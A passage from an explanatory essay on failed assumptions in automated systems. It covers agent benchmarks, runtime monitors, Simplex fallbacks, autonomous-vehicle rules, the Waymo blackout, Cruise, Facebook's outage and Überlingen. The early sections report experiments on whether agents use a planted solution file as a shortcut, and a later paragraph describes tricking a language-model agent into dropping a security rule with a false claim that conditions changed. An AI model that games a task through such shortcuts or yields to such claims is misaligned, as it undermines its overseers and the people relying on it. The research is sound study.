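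Written reasoning may leave out what led to an action, and GLM-4.7 was also one of the two models it was judging. The experiments offer better evidence. When the researchers put the solution in README.md, a file agents routinely open, 37.5 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs used it, compared with 37.1 per cent when the file was called solution.sh. Scruples about opening the file are therefore unlikely to explain why most runs didn't use the solution.

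The researchers also prompted the agent, when the solution appeared, to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This raised use from 37 to 53 per cent, although the prompt gave no permission to use a solution. When they told the agent to run the file, it did so 95 per cent of the time, but an instruction also gives permission, so the agent may previously have held back for lack of it. On Terminal-Bench, the better explanation is that the agent overlooked the solution. On AppWorld, where the label was explicit and hardly any agent used the command, reluctance to act without permission is harder to rule out.

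Ignoring a shortcut also differs from following a lapsed assumption, because the agent's own plan might have worked. On AppWorld, the hidden solution raised the success rate of one model, gpt-oss-120b, by only 2.6 points. More narrowly, both the study and the AGNI results show that information can enter an agent's log without affecting what the agent does next.

When Engländer and colleagues gave agents on SWE-Bench a dedicated file editor, the agents completed more tasks but less often used the solutions they saw. The researchers suggest that agents with a familiar tool apply it without first looking around. They also tried three kinds of training on example runs, including one that removed files partway through and later put them back, but none made agents more likely to use what they found. The training that worked for Singh and colleagues rewarded success in changed environments, which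 may explain the difference.

### A hidden rule that changes

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which includes the newest models in these studies, tests whether agents can tell that a rule they have learned no longer holds. In each of 256 episodes, the agent decides how strongly to intervene in a series of cases. In a factory, for example, its four choices might range from leaving a machine alone to shutting it down. The best choice depends on a hidden rule that uses only some of each case's measurements. The agent can try as many invented cases as it likes to discover the rule. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. A new measurement replaces one that used to matter, and the effect of a third is reversed.

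The score is zero for random choices and 100 per cent for perfect ones. The table also shows how many earlier trials the agent repeated after the change and how well it identified what had changed.

| Model | Score | Old trials repeated, per episode | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 10.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 16.0 | 44.5% |
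| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 0.7 | 10.0% |

The researchers asked each agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3 per cent of eligible episodes overall and in 65.6 per cent of those with GPT-6 Luna. The researchers knew the true rule, so they could judge these answers without a language model. Some agents had not learned the first rule properly, so an identical description does not always mean that the agent kept a belief that had once been correct.

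Agents found it harder to reverse a belief than to replace one. In 17.7 per cent of episodes, they identified the measurement that had dropped out and the one that replaced it, but missed the reversal. The opposite happened in 4.1 per cent.

Repeating an old trial is the most direct way to detect a change, because a different result from the same case means that the rule has changed. An unexpected result from a new case might only mean that the agent had misunderstood the old rule. Most models recognized the change better in episodes with more repeated trials. But when the researchers forced agents to run more trials of any kind, the average number of different trials rose from 34 to 54 and the average score fell by two points. Simply telling an agent to check more often may therefore not help.

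The test is harsher than many real jobs in that, by default, it removes completed cases and the agent's choices from the log, leaving only the payoffs and the agent's own trials. When Wang and colleagues left the completed cases in, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. But Qwen3.8-27B scored lower, and it cut back its own trials the most. The researchers suggest that it relied on old cases that the new rule had made misleading, as the delivery agent relied on the old reading of the south door.

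Newer models may handle changes better, but the evidence from GPT-6 Sol is mixed. On average, models scored 6.2 points higher in episodes where the rule never changed than in those where it did, but GPT-6 Sol scored about the same in both. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was already performing close to its limit. Yet all six models that scored well above chance, including GPT-6 Sol, did worse immediately after a change, by an average of 26.9 points. By the last two batches of cases, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. These findings are hard to reconcile unless GPT-6 Sol also learned less in the unchanging episodes, perhaps because nothing prompted it to explore again.

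A newer version of a model is not always better. On STT-Arena, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about six points lower than DeepSeek-V3.2. The newest OpenAI model in that test was GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and the GPT-6 models, so agents may now be able to score higher than 35.39 per cent.

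## Monitoring assumptions and falling back safely

Many of the agents in these tests received evidence that conditions had changed but kept to their plans. Engineers can add a separate runtime monitor so that they don't have to rely on the main system to notice a change. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor as something that periodically evaluates a running system and raises an alert when the system misbehaves. But an alert achieves little if nobody has decided what should follow it, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 emails.

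### A monitor for road friction

Suppose a driverless car chooses its speed on the assumption that the coefficient of friction between its tyres and the road, $\mu$, is at least 0.5. This is a typical value for a wet road, while packed snow gives about 0.2. A car that brakes as hard as its grip allows stops in a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. From 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car needs 22.9 metres at a friction of 0.5 and 57.3 metres at 0.2. To stop within the original 22.9 metres on snow, it has to slow to

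$$15\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{0.5}} \approx 9.5 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 34 km/h. If it stays at 15 metres per second and starts braking 22.9 metres from an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at 11.6 metres per second. These figures ignore the short delay before the brakes act.

To monitor this assumption, the designers need a sensor, and they also have to settle every row of this table before the car drives in snow.

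| What the designers specify | For the friction monitor |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Friction is at least 0.5 on the road just ahead |
| Signal | An estimate from wheel slip, air temperature and reports from other cars |
| Threshold | An estimate below 0.58 |
| Response | Slow to 9.5 metres per second |
| Deadline | Before the car reaches the slippery stretch |
| Who decides | The car slows by itself, and a manager decides whether to call the fleet in |

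The hardest part of monitoring an assumption is finding a signal that shows whether it still holds. A car, for example, can measure how much grip its tyres have only by using that grip. If it brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared without slipping, it has shown that the coefficient of friction is at least 0.1, but it would have to brake at 4.9 to confirm 0.5. Designers therefore add indirect signals such as temperature, and each relies on its own assumption, for instance that cold roads are the slippery ones.

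The threshold is higher than 0.5 because the estimate may be too optimistic. Kapoor and colleagues use conformal prediction to set thresholds from past cases. For the car, engineers could make 99 test drives on roads of known friction and rank them by how much the car overestimated the grip. If the 95th smallest overestimate is 0.08, the car has at most a 5 per cent chance of overestimating by more than 0.08 on a new drive in similar conditions. Summer test drives would not justify the threshold in winter.

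The deadline follows from the braking formula. The car needs about 14 metres to slow to 9.5 metres per second if it detects the snow while still on good road, but 34 metres if it detects the snow only once it is driving on it. In the second case, it can't stop within its planned stopping distance until it has slowed down.

A monitor can also give earlier warning by reporting how much margin is left. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, a monitor compares camera images with reference pictures to check that a robot's gripper is not holding an object. It accepts a difference of up to 0.409. Over four steps, the difference rose from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. An alarm that sounds only when the limit is passed would have sounded at the fourth step, although the margin had been shrinking since the first.

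Finally, the monitor needs a way to report when it cannot determine whether an assumption holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report an "unknown" or degraded status when observations are missing or its own assumptions fail. Otherwise the car might treat a dead friction sensor as a sign of good grip.

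### Handing over while recovery is still possible

A system needs a fallback to switch to when its main controller can no longer be trusted at all. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions, backed up by a second controller that performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A switch monitors the system's state and transfers control to the simpler controller when necessary. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

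The switch has to act before the system is in danger. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The switch allows the advanced controller's next command only if the resulting state will certainly be in $R$. Once the system has left $R$, handing control to the simple controller does not help, because it can no longer keep the system safe.

For a car approaching a stationary lorry, the simple controller might do nothing except brake in a straight line. $R$ then contains every state in which the distance to the lorry is at least $v^2/2\mu g$. At 15 metres per second and 80 metres from the lorry, the car can continue for

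$$\frac{80 - 22.9}{15} \approx 3.8 \text{ seconds}$$

before it has to brake, if friction is 0.5. At 0.2, it has only 1.5 seconds. A switch that still assumes 0.5 on a snowy road will wait for the full 3.8 seconds, and the car will hit the lorry at 11.6 metres per second. The proof that the simple controller is safe depends on the same assumption about friction as the advanced controller's plan, so the switch also needs the friction monitor's estimate.

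Zheng and colleagues propose a layer of this kind for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. A learned controller would drive, a verified controller would be ready to take over, and written contracts would list the conditions each component relies on, such as sensor quality and maximum delay. Their paper is a research agenda, so it does not show how well the arrangement works. Simplex requires engineers to verify only the simple controller and the switch, which is an advantage over synthesis methods that build tolerance for broken assumptions into one controller.

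The fallback also requires a safe state that the simple controller can reach. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person.

### Operational design domains

Regulators ask makers of automated vehicles to list some of their assumptions in advance. These describe the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

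California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must identify the domain in which its vehicles are designed to drive themselves and certify that they are designed to be incapable of doing so outside it. For ordinary cars, the manufacturer must also have tested for at least 50,000 miles throughout that domain before it applies to deploy them. To change the permitted conditions later, it must test for another 25,000 miles and update its safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require a new approval, including a change in the days of operation.

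These requirements suit changes that the manufacturer plans. A vehicle may also leave its domain because conditions around it change, for example when snow starts to fall, and it cannot switch itself off in traffic. Its response depends on its level of automation, on a scale published by the engineering body SAE International. A level 3 vehicle asks a person in the driver's seat to take over. A level 4 vehicle has to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which generally means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of officials diverting a heavy truck from its usual freeway. If the detour lies outside the truck's domain, the truck may have to move to a minimal risk condition.

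On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted an international regulation on automated driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. The regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026), and requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment.

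The weak point in such rules is the definition of a safe stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has argued for four years that the minimal risk condition needs a "floor", a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. In his view, a vehicle that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. An April 2026 SAE note on the draft UN text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), identified a related gap in which manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach the condition but not a stop in an unsafe place. GlobalAutoRegs also records a proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group to make the rules for handovers clearer by requiring the vehicle to fall back by itself when a person has too little time to take over.

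### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

In some cases, though, a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. They relied on the assumption that somebody would answer promptly, which is reasonable when a few cars have unrelated problems but not when a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

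In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that it detected dark traffic signals from noon and had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

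A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a blackout raises this to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After five minutes, 50 cars are waiting and a new request takes two and a half minutes to answer. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the delay is 15 minutes. An alarm on the number of incoming requests would sound in the first minute, before anybody complained about a blocked junction.

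SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 in the area. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which is consistent with Waymo's percentages. Waymo's own total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour.

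Experts interviewed at the time suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The later filing points to the backlog instead. Waymo has an interest in how people see the event, but its explanation fits the fact that nearly all the cars eventually continued without anyone coming to move them. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith likewise suggested that companies may manage overloaded queues badly and treat each vehicle as independent, even when one robotaxi is blocking another.

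It was also unclear who should decide to stop the service. San Francisco's mayor said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. A plan with a set limit on waiting times would have given Waymo's staff a reason to act without that call.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The alert is a runtime monitor for the assumption that failed. Waymo's filing does not specify the alert's threshold or how quickly staff must act on it. The regional mark needs an exit condition. Somebody could remove it when the power returns, or it could expire unless renewed.

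California's new rules require driverless car companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports. The rules also let local officials order vehicles out of an emergency area electronically. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials had complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond.

### Fallbacks with assumptions of their own

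Waymo's cars stood still when they should have moved, but a robotaxi in the same city had earlier made the opposite mistake. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran into her and stopped. It should have stayed there, but its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet.

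Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, since a car that stays in its lane can cause a second crash. But it assumes nobody is under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them as a person. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars so that the cars would stay in place after a similar collision.

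Staying put also depends on assumptions, such as the car not being on a railway crossing. A better rule might be to stay put after a collision until a person has looked at the camera images. That rule works only if somebody is available to look, so it could fail in a citywide emergency, as Waymo's confirmation requests did in the blackout.

In Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, a reasonable fallback failed because every site used it at the same time. According to *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), by the company's engineering head, Santosh Janardhan, somebody issued a command during routine maintenance to check the spare capacity of the network that links Facebook's data centres, and it disconnected the whole network. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

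Facebook's name servers, which other computers use to find its services, sit at smaller sites around the world. If a site could not reach the data centres, its name servers withdrew their routes, the announcements that other networks use to reach them. This rule was meant for a fault at one site, when withdrawing the routes would send users to a healthy site. On 4 October, every site lost contact with the data centres, so they all withdrew their routes and nobody could reach the name servers, although they were still running.

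The other sites were no use as backups because one command had cut them all off, just as one design error had disabled both of Ariane 5's inertial units.

The data centres were already unreachable, so the withdrawal was not the sole cause of the outage, but it did make recovery harder. Many of Facebook's internal tools also depended on the name servers, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours. Facebook had often rehearsed large failures, but never the loss of its whole internal network.

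Some load balancers have a safeguard against this kind of mass withdrawal. If every machine fails its health check at once, the load balancer keeps sending traffic to all of them, because a faulty check or a shared problem is more likely than separate faults in every machine. This would be the wrong choice if all the machines really were returning corrupted data.

### Leading indicators for organisations

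A program can monitor friction or queue length, but many assumptions concern people and institutions. The laboratory's release code depended on which contractor cleaned the building. Leveson extended her control-loop analysis for cases like this in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015).

Companies often judge their safety by counting minor accidents, which may have little to do with the conditions that lead to a major one. Leveson proposes starting from the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that one of these assumptions has failed or is weakening. For each indicator, the organisation records which assumption it concerns, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption no longer holds. She takes several other measures from a planning method developed by the research organisation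 RAND. Shaping actions help keep an assumption true, hedging actions prepare for its failure, and signposts are foreseeable events that should prompt a review.

| Measure | At the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The cleaning crew knows that it has to enter the release code |
| Shaping action | Put the code procedure in the cleaning contract |
| Regular check | Ask the crew to release a practice quarantine every six months |
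| Signpost | A change of contractor |
| Hedging action | Let the duty manager release the doors after a surface test |

A signpost would have suited Waymo's confirmation checks, which dated from when the service was much smaller. A rule to review the checks each time the fleet doubled might have led somebody to ask what would happen if every car sent a request at once. Boeing could similarly have used flight data to check every month that false height readings on its 737s were as rare as it had assumed.

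The choice of indicator also matters. California used to require reports of "disengagements", occasions when a test vehicle left autonomous mode. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The department now asks for reports of failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. A company could also have improved its disengagement figures by telling test drivers to intervene less, which would have made testing more dangerous.

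Regular checks take time, and companies may prefer to report only when something changes. In its filing, Waymo supported a proposal to end the annual renewal of certain exemptions from passenger-transport rules. A company would instead reapply only if changes to its vehicles or operations made the original justification untrue. This avoids pointless paperwork, but it relies on the company to notice the change, whereas an annual renewal makes someone check.

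Leveson's approach covers only the assumptions an organisation has identified, and she recommends finding them through hazard analysis. The case for her method rests mainly on how well it explains past accidents, and there is little evidence yet on whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

### Reasons to keep following a rule

A system that abandons its rules too easily can be as dangerous as one that never does. Real lapses are usually rare, so even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the friction assumption fails on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of these failures but gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other trips. Over 100,000 trips, it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, or about 21 for each correct one. As with CUSUM charts and drift detectors, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor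 then detects some real lapses late or not at all.

People can also set off a fallback on purpose. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stopped because it could not identify the problem, and stopping is normally a sensible precaution. At the laboratory, a thief might telephone the guard during a quarantine and claim that the crew has finished cleaning. A language-model agent would be just as easy to exploit if it dropped a security rule whenever it received a message that circumstances had changed. Guards and agents should therefore give little weight to a claim that an assumption has lapsed unless it comes with evidence the claimant could not easily fake, such as a surface test by the laboratory's own staff.

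How much evidence to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumption has lapsed, $C_E$ the cost of switching when it still holds (too early), and $C_L$ the extra cost of carrying on when it has lapsed (too late). Switching has the lower expected cost if

$$p\,C_L > (1-p)\,C_E, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_E}{C_E + C_L}$$

For the car, slowing from 15 to 9.5 metres per second adds about 39 seconds to each kilometre, so $C_E$ is 39 seconds. Suppose the car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing an emergency stop in that kilometre, and the resulting crash on snow would be as bad as losing 5,000 hours. $C_L$ is then half an hour, or 1,800 seconds, and the car should slow down if the chance of snow is above about 2 per cent. Since 1 in 22 of the monitor's alarms is correct, the chance of snow after an alarm is about 4.5 per cent, so the car should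 slow down at each alarm even though nearly all of them are false.

The car needs stronger evidence to justify a more drastic response. If it stopped in its lane instead, another vehicle might run into it. If the expected harm from that were also worth 1,800 seconds, the car should stop only if it were at least 50 per cent sure of snow, even if stopping removed the danger from snow entirely. It should slow down at the first suspicion of snow, which also gives it more time to collect evidence before it has to do anything drastic.

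Waymo faced a similar choice on a larger scale. Suspending the service at 5 pm would have lost fares and left some people without a ride during a blackout. Waiting until 5:55 pm let more cars block junctions. Waymo could also have stopped accepting new trips near dark signals while it waited to see whether the backlog cleared.

### Überlingen

Sometimes both mistakes can be fatal and there is no mild response to try first. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects a possible collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

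| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide while both are descending |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Boeing crew had followed TCAS, and the Tupolev crew had followed the controller.

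The controller was working alone at two workstations, with some of his equipment out of use for maintenance, and he noticed the conflict late. His instruction was reasonable when he gave it, but TCAS issued its advice seven seconds later. His screen did not show that advice, so he did not know about it when he repeated the instruction. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

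TCAS assigns the two aircraft opposite directions, so each crew's advice is safe only if the other crew does not manoeuvre against theirs. If one crew complies and the other does the opposite, both aircraft will head for the same altitude. The Tupolev crew had no good evidence that TCAS was wrong, but a controller, whose authority they were used to accepting, had given them a conflicting instruction. The BFU found that the rules for such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

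Following TCAS was right in this accident because it was using correct information that the controller lacked, and because two crews who can't consult each other need one rule that both will follow. That doesn't mean people should always follow an automated system. Pilots on the 737 MAX would have flown into the ground if they had followed MCAS, which was acting on a false reading.

TCAS had relied on the assumption that both crews would follow its advice. A later version, 7.1, checks whether they do. If one crew is not following the advice and the aircraft are still converging, the system can reverse its advice to the other crew. Pilots are still supposed to follow TCAS's advice.
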